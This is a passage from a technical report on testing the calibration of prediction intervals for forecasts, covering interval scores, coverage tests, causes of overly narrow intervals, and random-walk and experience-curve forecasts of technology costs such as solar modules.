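The interval score compares forecasters fairly only when they all aim for equal tails. Askanazi and colleagues give an example with a skewed distribution and a nominal coverage of 75 percent. One forecaster reports the shortest interval with exactly 75 percent coverage, which is 0.13 wide and has all its misses on one side. Another reports an interval that is 0.19 wide and covers only 70 percent. The second interval is wider and covers less, but it has the better expected score (0.26 against 0.29) because its limits are closer to those of the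 equal-tailed interval. They take this as a reason to replace intervals with full probability distributions, which can be compared without this problem. The problem doesn't arise for the regression and random-walk intervals, which have equal tails by construction.

### Averages that hide opposite failures

Suppose half the technologies in a test are steady and half are volatile, and a forecaster gives them all 80 percent intervals of the same width. If the intervals contain 95 percent of outcomes for the steady half and 65 percent for the volatile half, average coverage is 80 percent. The method would pass Kupiec's test, although its intervals are too wide for the steady technologies and too narrow for the volatile ones.

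Lopez points out that prediction intervals which ignore changes in a series' volatility may have the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage at any given moment, because they are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones.

A study of birth rates is a good model of how to look for such failures. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of the total fertility rate, roughly the number of births per woman, in 144 countries and territories. They forecast up to 15 years ahead from each of three origins, 1995, 2000 and 2006. They compared a small neural network, NeuralTFR, with several regressions and with BayesTFR, the statistical model behind the United Nations projections. They reported coverage, width and interval score for three groups of populations and three ranges of lead time,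 and compared the shares of misses above and below the intervals.

On average across populations, BayesTFR's intervals contained close to the stated share of outcomes. But among populations that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, 19.6 percent of outcomes fell below its 80 percent intervals, when the expected share is 10 percent. In that group, coverage dropped to about 63 percent at lead times of 11 to 15 years. Its central forecasts were too high by an average of 0.08 births for populations that started below 1.5, and too low by 0.09 for those that started at 2.1 or above, so the errors partly cancel in an overall average.

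Ciganda and colleagues found an even larger hidden difference when they varied how much a regression model smoothed across forecast years. The model's average error on the data they used to choose the amount of smoothing was almost the same with smoothing (0.166) as without it (0.167), so a tester who looked only at that average would have had little reason to prefer the smoothed version. But for populations that started below 1.5 births, the 80 percent intervals at 11 to 15 years contained 79.6 percent of outcomes with smoothing and 61.8 percent without it.

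Coverage also varied widely between populations. NeuralTFR's 95 percent intervals contained every outcome in 57 percent of populations, but fewer than 80 percent of outcomes in another 6 percent. Some of this spread would occur even with perfectly calibrated intervals, because a country whose birth rate falls outside the interval one year is usually still outside it the next. Coverage figures for single populations are therefore more useful for choosing which populations to investigate than for judging the method.

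Mean interval scores also need care, because a few bad forecasts can decide them. At the 95 percent level, the score multiplies an outcome's distance outside the interval by 40. For populations below 1.5 births per woman, one of the regressions had a better mean score than NeuralTFR at this level, yet NeuralTFR scored better in 80 percent of those populations. A few large misses in Hong Kong and Macao account for the difference.

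Ciganda and colleagues grouped populations by their fertility rate at the forecast origin. Groups that depend on the outcome will produce lopsided results, however good the method is. For example, if a tester picks out the technologies whose costs later fell fastest, most of the misses among them will be below the interval.

### Errors that make a test too favourable

*Choosing the model after seeing the outcomes.* Someone who has seen the ten-origin table might use its outcomes to choose a simpler rule, that next year's change will be within 6.5 of this year's. On those same ten outcomes, the rule hits eight times, misses once on each side and has an interval score of 16.0, better than either version of the random walk. These results aren't evidence that the rule works, because the outcomes used to test it are the ones used to choose 6.5.

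Choosing settings fairly requires holding back some of the data from before the origin. Ciganda and colleagues set aside the ten years that ended at each origin, chose the settings that forecast those years best, and then refitted the model with all the data up to the origin. But they acknowledge that they designed their regressions after examining NeuralTFR's forecasts for the test years, so their comparison isn't fully independent of those results. Few researchers can avoid this problem completely when the history is well known. It helps to report every model tried, including the ones that did badly.

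*Using revised data.* Statistical agencies and researchers correct old figures, but a forecaster at the origin had only the uncorrected figures. If later corrections removed errors from the training data, the test will probably make the method look better than it would have performed in use. The remedy is to use the version of the data that existed at each origin, and to decide in advance whether to score the intervals against the first published outcome or the latest one. Cutting today's table at the origin is not enough, because the remaining rows may contain later corrections, as they often do for measures of AI progress.

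Filling gaps can cause a similar leak. If a series has costs for 2004 and 2008 and the tester draws a straight line between them, the figure for 2006 depends on the 2008 cost. Ciganda and colleagues filled gaps this way but calculated forecast errors only for years with real estimates. When they chose the settings, they also left out populations whose latest inputs would have depended on later observations.

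A coverage test requires observations that were not used to fit the trend. A chart showing nearly all the past observations inside the shaded band is not such a test, because a fitted line lies closer to its own training data than to new observations, especially in short series. For a trend regression fitted to six yearly observations with independent, normally distributed deviations, the correct 80 percent prediction interval contains about 99 percent of those six observations on average. With 20 observations, it still contains about 85 percent of them, although it would contain only 80 percent of new observations.

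## Why fitted intervals come out too narrow

On large collections of series, most methods' intervals miss more often than their nominal coverage allows. One early test used the M-competition, in which forecasters applied different methods to the same 1,001 series. In *Confidence intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) counted the observations that fell outside the intervals, which this report calls prediction intervals. The share of misses was close to the theoretical one for the data used in fitting, but much higher for later values across the great majority of series, lead times and methods.

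Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000), in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, derived prediction intervals for exponential smoothing methods, which forecast from weighted averages of past data and give recent observations the most weight. They applied the methods to series from the M-competition and the M3-competition. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, Rob Hyndman reports the coverage result from the version of the paper published in 2002. On data held back from the fit, nominal 95 percent intervals might contain only 71 to 87 percent of outcomes. If the errors were normally distributed, that coverage would mean their actual spread was 1.3 to 1.9 times the predicted spread.

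Under-coverage isn't inevitable. Entrants in the 2018 M4 competition were asked for 95 percent intervals as well as central forecasts for 100,000 series. According to MOFC's *M4 competition*, the organisers ranked the intervals by a scaled interval score and also published how far each method's coverage was from 95 percent. Of about 50 valid entries, 18 gave intervals for every series. *The M4 Competition*, the paper on the results, reports that the two most accurate methods also did very well at setting 95 percent intervals. According to University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*, the winner, Slawek Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, also had the most precise intervals. But these were the best entries in a large contest, and an entrant with 100,000 series can measure how large forecast errors usually are, which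 someone with 15 yearly prices for one technology can't do.

Standard methods also came fairly close to nominal coverage on some of the M4 data. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) forecast the final 18 months of 1,000 monthly M4 series with nominal 80 percent intervals. Automatic exponential smoothing covered 78.4 percent of outcomes, and the Theta method, which won the M3 competition, covered 72.3 percent. Automatic ARIMA, which chooses from a family of models that includes the random walk with drift, covered 77.9 percent. These shortfalls are much smaller than Hyndman's, but 80 percent intervals are less sensitive to rare large errors, and the series were long, with a median of 281 observations before the forecast.

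### Future shocks and estimated parameters

Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast: future random errors, the parameter estimates, the choice of model for the past data, and whether the process that produced those data will continue. He writes that the usual intervals account only for the first.

Forecasters often leave out the second source for convenience. *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) describes the common "plug-in" method, in which the forecaster treats the estimated parameters as the true ones. The resulting intervals are too narrow, and for most time series models there is no exact correction because the estimates depend on the data in a complicated way.

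The random walk with drift is one of the few models with a simple correction, but not all software applies it. Hyndman's post compares two functions from the same R package that fit this model, only one of which accounts for error in the estimated drift. His example has 50 simulated observations and forecasts up to 40 steps ahead. At 40 steps, the correct interval is about 35 percent wider than one that ignores the drift error. A nominal 95 percent interval that ignores it would cover about 85 percent of outcomes.

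Technology series are often shorter, which makes the problem worse. In the earlier forecast from five yearly changes, the shortcut interval used the normal multiplier and counted only future shocks. Its coverage can be calculated exactly if the data really follow a random walk with drift:

1. The half-width of the shortcut interval is 1.645 × K̂ × √5, where K̂ is the estimated volatility.
2. With the drift error included, the correct standard error is K̂ × √10, as calculated earlier.
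3. Dividing the half-width by the correct standard error gives 1.645/√2, or 1.163. An outcome falls inside the interval when its normalized error is between −1.163 and 1.163.
4. The normalized error follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a probability of 69.1 percent of being in that range.

The nominal 90 percent interval covers about 69 percent of outcomes, even though the model is correct and the process has not changed. Coverage would rise to 82 percent if the interval included the drift error but kept the normal multiplier, and to 79 percent if it used the t multiplier but ignored the drift error.

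The same calculation for other cases shows how the loss depends on record length and lead time. All intervals in this table have a nominal coverage of 90 percent.

| Yearly changes in the training window | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 69% | 60% |
| 20 | 87% | 84% | 80% |

When a trend is fitted to 20 changes, parameter error lowers coverage only modestly at short lead times. It therefore can't be the whole explanation when long series have much lower coverage.

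### The choice of model

Forecasters usually choose a model using the same data they fit it to. A simulation in the freerangestats.info post isolates the effect of this choice on coverage. It generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from one ARIMA model, fitted a model to the first 90 observations of each series, and forecast the last ten. Coverage was just below the nominal 80 and 95 percent when the correct form of the model was specified in advance and only the parameters were estimated. It was noticeably lower when the fitting program also selected the form, and the gap grew with lead time.

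That simulation favored the method because the true model was always among the candidates. In practice, all the candidates may be wrong. Chatfield cites Draper (1995), who examined ten econometric models for predicting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models often gave very different intervals, and none contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20 percent of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty about the future within the chosen model. An interval that includes only that part is about 45 percent as wide as it should be. If the total error were normally distributed, a nominal 90 percent interval of this kind would cover about 54 percent of outcomes.

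A common mistake with technology trends is to fit a straight line to data that follow a random walk, which makes the prediction intervals too narrow. The resulting loss of coverage can be approximated for a line fitted to 20 yearly observations and extended five years.

When n observations follow a random walk with volatility K, the expected sum of their squared distances from a fitted line is K²(n² − 4)/15. For 20 observations this is 26.4K². Dividing by the 18 degrees of freedom gives 1.467K², so the residual standard deviation, s, is about 1.21K. The earlier example with the same dates had a square-root term of 1.169 and a t multiplier of 1.734. Multiplying s by both gives a prediction interval with a half-width of about 2.45K.

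*The actual error.* The five future shocks contribute a variance of 5K². The extended line is also in the wrong place, because it doesn't start from the latest observation and its slope is partly an accident of past shocks. To find this second contribution, let V(k) be the sum of the weights that the first k observations have in the line's forecast. A shock between observations k and k + 1 adds V(k) times its size to the error. For a forecast five years ahead,

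V(k) = k/20 + (14.5/665) × k(k − 20)/2

and the squares of V(1) to V(19) add up to 4.35. The total variance is therefore 9.35K², and the standard deviation is 3.06K. The regression formula gives 1.42K, less than half as much.

The half-width is 0.80 times the actual standard deviation, so a normally distributed error would fall inside the interval about 58 percent of the time. This assumes that s always equals its typical value, but in a random walk s varies a lot from one series to another. Neighbouring observations are so closely related that the 20 residuals give about as much information on the scatter as five independent ones would. Using a t distribution with five degrees of freedom instead of the normal reduces the coverage to roughly 55 percent.

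By the same approximation, the actual coverage of these nominal 90 percent intervals would be a little over 40 percent at ten years and about a third at 20, even though the formula included the t multiplier and allowed for error in the slope. The residuals would give some warning, because they would stay above or below the line for several years at a time. Chatfield recommends checking for such patterns before using a theoretical formula, although 20 observations are too few to determine which model is right.

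Forecast errors are larger when the model has to be chosen, even automatically, than when its correct form is known. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared automatic ARIMA with a version that was given the correct form. On three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, having to choose the form raised the average forecast error by 10 to 14 percent.

### Choosing a series because its past looks clean

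Chatfield notes that when an analyst selects the best-fitting of several models, the fit looks better than it is. Picard and Cook (1984) called this the optimism principle. Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a well-known set of airline data. Their one-step-ahead forecast errors on new data typically had about twice the standard deviation of the errors on the training data. The ratio was larger for more complicated networks, which fitted the training data better but forecast worse.

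Choosing between series can have the same effect. People extrapolating a technology trend naturally prefer a measure that has followed a clear trend. Some of these measures really are steady, but others have only looked steady by chance, so their estimated volatility is too low and the interval is too narrow.

As an extreme case, suppose ten technologies all follow random walks with the same true volatility, and a forecaster has five yearly changes for each. The forecaster calculates the full interval for each one, using the t multiplier and including the error in the estimated drift. Across all ten, the nominal 90 percent intervals cover 90 percent of outcomes. But if the forecaster publishes only the forecast for the technology with the lowest estimated volatility, coverage falls to about 65 percent. Even with only two technologies to choose from, the same selection reduces coverage to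 84 percent.

These figures don't depend on the lead time, because the selection affects only the volatility estimate. The effect would be smaller if the technologies differed in true volatility, because the smoothest record would then often belong to a steadier technology. It would also be smaller for longer records, because chance affects their volatility estimates less. I know of no published test that measures this effect for technology forecasts, so the calculation shows only that it could be large.

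### When the process changes

The last of Hyndman's four sources of uncertainty is whether the process will continue as before. A formula fitted to past data doesn't include changes that haven't happened yet. Chatfield mentions the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War, which abruptly changed many economic series, and says such turning points are notoriously difficult to predict.

A change that has already happened can make the intervals either too narrow or too wide. Suppose a forecaster fits a random walk with drift to 20 yearly changes in log cost, whose true volatility is 0.15, and calculates a nominal 90 percent interval for five years ahead. The table gives the approximate coverage after two kinds of change. In one, the cost jumps once by a factor of 4.5, or ten times the volatility on the log scale. In the other, the yearly fall in log cost permanently increases from 0.10 to 0.30.

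| Change | Halfway through the training window | Just after the forecast origin |
|---|---|---|
| One jump in cost | Over 99% | About 1% |
| Faster yearly fall | About 76% | About 18% |

A jump inside the training window is one very large change among 20 ordinary ones. It raises the estimated volatility from 0.15 to about 0.37, which makes the interval more than twice as wide as it needs to be. A faster decline inside the window raises the estimate only to about 0.18, but the forecast uses the average of the old and new rates, 0.20 a year, so after five years it is too high by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. If either change comes after the forecast origin, the interval has its ordinary width and the outcome usually falls outside it.

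Ebrahim and El-Kotory also found over-coverage from past jumps, in a much larger simulation. Their result is the main evidence that fitted intervals are not always too narrow. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations before the forecast origin, and forecast the next 12 steps with nominal 80 percent intervals. Averaged over the processes, the classical methods' intervals covered less than 80 percent of outcomes with 24 observations, but 80 percent or more with at least 96.

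One of the nine processes had a sudden jump of ten noise standard deviations, 70 percent of the way through the training data. The jump inflated the estimated variance, which made the classical methods' intervals much wider, and every one of those methods covered between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of outcomes on those series. TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on many other series, covered 83 to 89 percent with intervals about half as wide, and it had the best interval score at every series length.

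This result doesn't show that intervals are safe against structural breaks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory put the jump before the origin because no method can forecast one that comes later. They also tested a jump in level, which adds much more to the estimated variance than a lasting change in the rate of progress does. A forecaster whose data include an old jump may get intervals that are too wide, but the next jump could still fall outside them.

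The over-coverage also raises the averages. Across the whole simulation, automatic ARIMA intervals covered 79.4 percent of outcomes, close to the nominal 80, but coverage for single processes ranged from 71 percent to 99 percent for the jump process. The 71 percent came from the process most like a technology trend, a series with steady drift in which part of each change carries over to the next, as often happens with technology costs. Automatic exponential smoothing covered only 62 percent of outcomes on those series.

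## Results for technology cost series

Farmer and Lafond tested random-walk forecasts on the cost records of 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They selected these from a set of 66, most of which came from a database that Bela Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute had compiled from the literature. At each forecast origin, they fitted a random walk with drift to the latest five yearly changes, then forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes.

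The training window is short so that there are more forecasts to test. Some records contain only eight or nine yearly values, and a 20-year window would have excluded most of the technologies.

Technologies with longer records supplied far more of the forecasts, because the number of forecasts a record allows grows roughly with the square of its length. The record lengths in the paper imply that United States milk, with 79 yearly values, supplied 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts. Six long records (milk, transistors, DRAM memory chips, solar modules, aluminium and magnesium) supplied 55 percent of the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally did not change the results qualitatively.

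### Errors twice as large as predicted

If each year's shock is independent of the last, the random-walk formula predicts the average squared normalized error at each lead time. The observed averages were about twice the predicted ones, though they grew with lead time in roughly the predicted pattern.

Farmer and Lafond compared the sizes and distribution of the errors but did not publish the share of outcomes inside any given interval. That share can be estimated roughly by assuming that every error was larger than predicted in the same proportion. Doubling the squared errors makes the errors 41 percent larger. For a nominal 90 percent interval from five changes, this reduces the effective multiplier from 2.13 to 1.51. With four degrees of freedom, that gives a coverage of about 79 percent.

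The explanation they settled on is that shocks carry over from one year to the next. In their extended model, the change in the logarithm of cost is

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

where vₜ is a new shock and θ is the fraction of it that arrives again in the following year. If θ is 0.63, a shock that raises the logarithm of cost by 0.10 this year adds another 0.063 next year, and the cost then stays 0.163 above where it would have been. Consecutive yearly changes have a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²), or 0.45.

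This makes distant forecasts less certain than the yearly changes suggest. Suppose the forecaster knows the drift and looks τ years ahead. All the future shocks except the last have time to take their full effect, 1 + θ. The last shock has only its first effect, and the latest shock before the forecast still has a fraction θ to come. If each shock has variance σ², the variance of the error is

σ²[(τ − 1)(1 + θ)² + 1 + θ²]

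The yearly changes have variance K² = σ²(1 + θ²). At a long lead time τ, the error variance is therefore close to τK² multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). This factor is 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

When the forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m changes, the formula becomes

variance of the error = K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

When θ is zero, this is the ordinary random-walk formula. With five changes and a lead time of five years, the variance is 16.3K² when θ = 0.63, compared with 10K² when θ is zero.

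That is an increase of 63 percent, less than the doubling in the data. The rest comes from underestimating volatility, because when neighbouring changes resemble each other, five of them vary less around their own average than a longer record would. The average estimate of K² from five such changes is about 18 percent too low, which raises the predicted increase at five years to a factor of two. The formula omits this effect and works poorly for such short windows, so Farmer and Lafond took their predictions for θ = 0.63 from simulated copies of the dataset.

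At lead times of three to 20 years, those predictions agreed very well with the observed errors. At one and two years, the errors were still larger than predicted, though within the range of the simulations. Farmer and Lafond considered whether occasional very large shocks could have caused the large errors instead. In their simulations, such shocks mostly increased the errors at short lead times, so they can't explain a doubling at ten or 20 years.

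### Where 0.63 came from

Estimates of θ from the individual records are much lower on average. Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for each technology and discarded eight estimates at or near 1 or −1, because such values suggested that the model or the estimation had failed. The other 45 averaged 0.27, and 35 of them were positive. Weighting each technology by its number of forecasts gave an average of 0.25.

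Yearly averaging could produce the typical single-technology θ of about 0.27 without any real carry-over, but it could not produce a θ of 0.63. Many of the records contain yearly averages, and Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk makes consecutive changes correlated. When prices move continuously through the year, the correlation between consecutive changes in the yearly averages is 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27.

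Farmer and Lafond estimated θ = 0.63 from the forecast errors. They simulated the whole dataset with different values of θ, divided the observed squared errors by the simulated ones at each of the 20 lead times, and picked the value that brought the average ratio closest to one. They chose θ to make the simulated and observed errors agree in overall size, so that agreement is not evidence for the model.

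The model could still have failed to match the data if its errors had been too small for every value of θ below 1, or if a value that fitted at five years had been far off at 15. Once rescaled, the pooled errors also had to follow a Student t distribution. Farmer and Lafond measured the distance from that distribution in three ways. With θ = 0.63, between 16 and 21 percent of simulated datasets were at least as far from it as the real data, so Farmer and Lafond accepted the model. With θ = 0.25, 0.1 to 1.1 percent were at least as far, so they rejected it. They rejected independent shocks even more strongly.

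The comparison is still biased in favour of θ = 0.63, because the same 6,391 errors were used to choose that value and to test it. Choosing θ on half the technologies and testing it on the other half would be fairer. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on random halves of the dataset, but only to check whether errors still grew with lead time in the same way.

It also isn't clear that θ measures carry-over. A drift that changes over time would produce larger errors than a constant one, and a θ chosen to match those errors would be larger as a result. This may partly explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.63. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified, and think θ probably differs between technologies. The larger value is safer for setting the width of an interval, whatever causes the errors.

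Forecast errors fell as the training window grew from four changes to 16, by about as much as a model with fixed parameters predicts. This counts against rapid changes in drift, because longer windows would eventually make the forecasts worse if old data quickly became misleading. Fewer than a third of the records were long enough for windows beyond 16, so results for the longest windows mainly describe a few old and well-recorded technologies.

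### The technologies that were left out

The 13 excluded technologies include crude oil, corn, petrol and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13 percent a year on the logarithmic scale. The selection test used each technology's full record, including years that a forecaster at an early origin could not have seen. A technology whose cost dropped for a decade and then rose back would probably fail the test, so the results would omit its large upward misses. The results therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, but a real forecaster knows only that a technology has improved so far.

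The sample is also unusual in consisting mostly of chemicals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies by the paper's own labels. Most of the chemical records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis made many of these chemicals more expensive to produce. Farmer and Lafond argue that better data would probably improve the forecasts, because some of their records mix prices with costs or ignore changes in quality. That may be true of the central forecasts, but records that continued through the 1970s could well have produced larger forecast errors.

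Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer lead times, progress tended to be slower than forecast. Costs were more often above the central forecast than below it, so they would also fall above intervals centred on that forecast more often than below them. The sample excluded technologies that stopped improving, so the selection is unlikely to have created this bias.

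The long-range evidence comes from few technologies. Judging by the record lengths, only nine technologies allow any forecast 20 years ahead, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that lead time are for milk, so the bias could reflect a slowdown in a few industries more than a general tendency in technology.

Technologies that improved faster were more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. A technology improving by 0.10 a year would typically have a volatility of about 0.10, and one improving by 0.50 a year would have a volatility of about 0.40. A forecaster can use this relationship to check whether the volatility estimated from a short record is suspiciously low.

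### Intervals from experience curves

An *experience curve* models a technology's cost as falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This rule is also called Wright's law, after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) derived prediction intervals for the rule and tested them on 51 of the same technologies.

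Their model resembles the random walk, except that the yearly fall in cost depends on how fast production grows:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω is the strength of the relationship and ηₜ is a permanent shock. The estimate of ω for solar modules is −0.38, which means the price falls by about 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production.

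If shocks are independent with variance σ², the forecast error has variance

σ²[τ + (total future growth)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth)]

where growth means the change in x. As before, the first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated parameter. When production keeps growing at a constant rate, the second term equals τ²/m and the formula is the same as for a random walk with drift.

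The formula gives wider intervals when growth speeds up. Suppose x grew by 0.10 a year for five years, and the forecast covers the next five. If growth continues at 0.10, the variance is (5 + 5)σ², or 10σ². If a large deployment programme raises growth to 0.30 a year, the second term becomes 1.5²/0.05, or 45, and the variance is 50σ². The interval is then more than twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, because an error in ω is multiplied by three times as much growth. Experience-curve intervals should therefore widen most in forecasts of how much a deployment programme would cut costs, which people often use these curves to make.

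Lafond and colleagues again used windows of five changes and lead times of up to 20 years. The experience curve was only slightly more accurate than the random walk, mainly at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts. When one method's error was large, the other's was usually large too, and in the same direction. The two methods give similar forecasts because cumulative production usually grows very steadily. A bad year greatly reduces annual output but barely changes the cumulative total, so the logarithm of that total follows nearly a straight line over time.

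The experience curve had an advantage in this comparison because Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual future production. They describe its forecasts as conditional on production. If they had also had to forecast production, the errors would have been larger, and its small advantage over the random walk might have disappeared. The test therefore shows how well the intervals work when future production is known.

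Uncertainty about production can be large in practice. The 90 percent interval from Wagenvoort and colleagues for solar power supply in 2050 spans a factor of 16. This is supply in one year, not cumulative module production, but if cumulative production were uncertain by the same factor, an ω of −0.38 would make the central price forecast 2.9 times as high at the low end of production as at the high end. This uncertainty adds to that from the shocks and the error in ω. It matters less to a government that controls deployment and wants to compare two plans, but that comparison is valid only if higher production lowers costs. Lower prices can also raise demand and therefore production, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

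The estimates of initial cumulative production also used future data. Most production records begin after the technology did, so Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production from the growth rate over the whole record, which someone forecasting from early in the record could not have known. They tried slightly different ways of constructing cumulative production, and the overall results changed little.

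Lafond and colleagues handled carry-over (θ) differently from the earlier paper, setting it to 0.19, the average from individual technologies. They found the errors compatible with simulations that used this value. Choosing θ to match the errors instead gave about 0.4, but this estimate changed with the training window and the maximum lead time, which they took as a sign that the model was not quite right. When they compared a random walk with the experience curve on solar modules, they used a θ of 0.23 for the random walk, although Farmer and Lafond had rejected 0.25. With a long record and a long lead time, intervals based on a θ of 0.63 are about 15 percent wider on the logarithmic scale than those based on 0.23.

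Later forecasts depend on these tests. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* forecasts the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers using methods it describes as statistically validated on more than 50 technologies. Its forecasts are conditional on deployment, so the validation supports the range of costs for a given deployment path but not the path itself.

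For young technologies, forecasters also have to choose, before fitting a curve, whether to assume that experience in one region or with one design lowers costs in others. *The structure of technological learning* finds that this choice can materially change projections for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, even at the same assumed learning rate. An interval from a single experience curve leaves this uncertainty out.

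### Experts and models against the costs of 2019

Both tests above used historical records that ended years before the tests. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert and model forecasts with costs observed in 2019 for the six energy technologies that had the necessary data. The expert forecasts came from surveys in which experts had given probability ranges for future costs. The model forecasts started from past dates and came from four models, each of which forecast costs from either time or cumulative production.

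The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so their nominal coverage was 90 percent. The abstract reports that the models' ranges contained the 2019 costs "much more often" than the experts' ranges did. It does not give the number of times either did, so it does not show how close either approach came to 90 percent. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from an Italian climate research centre, adds that some of the models captured the observed costs more often than others.

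Part of the difference probably comes from the width of the ranges. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges. Width isn't the whole explanation, because the models' central forecasts were also closer to the 2019 costs.

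The median forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a change across the whole energy sector, as policies and markets advanced several technologies together. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias at long lead times, so neither result justifies shifting every forecast up or down.

Six technologies are also too few to establish a general bias. Even if the median forecasts were correct and the technologies independent, five or more of the six would turn out cheaper than forecast about 11 percent of the time. Such one-sided results should be more common than this because the technologies share policies and markets. Diaz Anadon, the study's senior author, stressed in CMCC's account that the results cover one period and a group of related technologies. The authors also warned against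 concluding that models beat experts in most cases, since the lead times were at most ten years and some expert ranges contained the outcome.

Experts may do better when they judge the technology instead of its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a design is and how much customization it needs, then used the answers to pick a range of learning rates. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. However, overlap between ranges is a different measure from empirical coverage, and results for three established technologies are weak evidence about new ones.

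### The solar forecast made from 2013

For the 2013 solar forecast, Farmer and Lafond combined θ = 0.63 with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, both estimated from 33 yearly changes. The median for 2024, 11 years ahead, is $0.82 × e^−1.1, or $0.27 in 2013 dollars. The formula for carried-over shocks gives a variance of 26.6K² and a standard error of 0.774. With normal multipliers, which Farmer and Lafond used for this long record, the 80 percent interval is $0.10 to $0.74 and the 95 percent interval is $0.06 to $1.24. The same parameters reproduce their estimate of a 5 percent chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

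The choice of θ visibly affects these limits. The solar record alone gave an estimate for θ of only 0.05, so most of the widening comes from errors in forecasting other technologies.

| θ | Source of the value | 80 percent interval for 2024 | 95 percent interval for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Solar prices alone | $0.13 to $0.59 | $0.08 to $0.88 |
| 0.25 | Average of individual technologies | $0.11 to $0.66 | $0.07 to $1.05 |
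| 0.63 | Matched to the pooled forecast errors | $0.10 to $0.74 | $0.06 to $1.24 |

Farmer and Lafond took their prices from consulting firms' reports of average selling prices, which differ from Gapminder's prices. The next table therefore compares ratios again. Each figure is a percentage of the 2013 price in the same series, adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Median | 80 percent interval | 95 percent interval | Gapminder's price |
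|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 61% | 33% to 111% | 24% to 153% | 59% |
| 2024 | 33% | 12% to 90% | 7% to 152% | Not compared |

The 2018 price falls inside the prediction interval for all three values of θ, so it doesn't help choose between them. The 2024 forecast has not yet been scored against a matched price. Its 80 percent interval is 9 to 66 cents in Gapminder's units, with a median of 24 cents. Scoring it would not be an independent test, because the shocks and drift error that contribute to the 2018 forecast error also contribute to the 2024 error. Under the model, the two errors have a correlation of about 0.7.

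When the origin is moved back five years, to 2008, the interval misses the actual price. In Gapminder's table, the price fell from $31.88 in 1980 to $4.15 in 2008, an average of 0.073 a year on the logarithmic scale. With that drift, 28 yearly changes and the same volatility and θ, the median forecast for 2013 is $2.88 and the 95 percent interval is $1.13 to $7.35. The actual price was $0.73, far below the lower limit, and Farmer and Lafond's $0.82 is also below it. The volatility of 0.15 makes the interval wider than it would otherwise be, because it includes large price falls after 2008 that the forecaster could not have seen.

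## What a small number of forecast dates can show

Suppose a forecaster makes ten independent forecasts with 90 percent intervals, and nine outcomes fall inside. The empirical coverage is 90 percent, but the true coverage could be anywhere from about 55 to 99.7 percent. That range is the exact binomial 95 percent confidence interval. If the true coverage were at the lower limit, nine or more outcomes would fall inside only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, the same would be true of nine or fewer.

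The range narrows slowly as forecasts accumulate. It is 68 to 99 percent for 18 hits in 20 forecasts, 78 to 97 percent for 45 in 50, and 82 to 95 percent for 90 in 100.

The usual shortcut is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. This gives an impossible range of 71 to 109 percent for nine hits in ten, and a range of zero width for ten hits in ten. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the shortcut's coverage is erratic even where textbooks call it safe. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. The Wilson interval for nine hits in ten is 60 to 98 percent. It is narrower than the exact interval, which guarantees at least 95 percent confidence whatever the true coverage is.

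### How often a test detects narrow intervals

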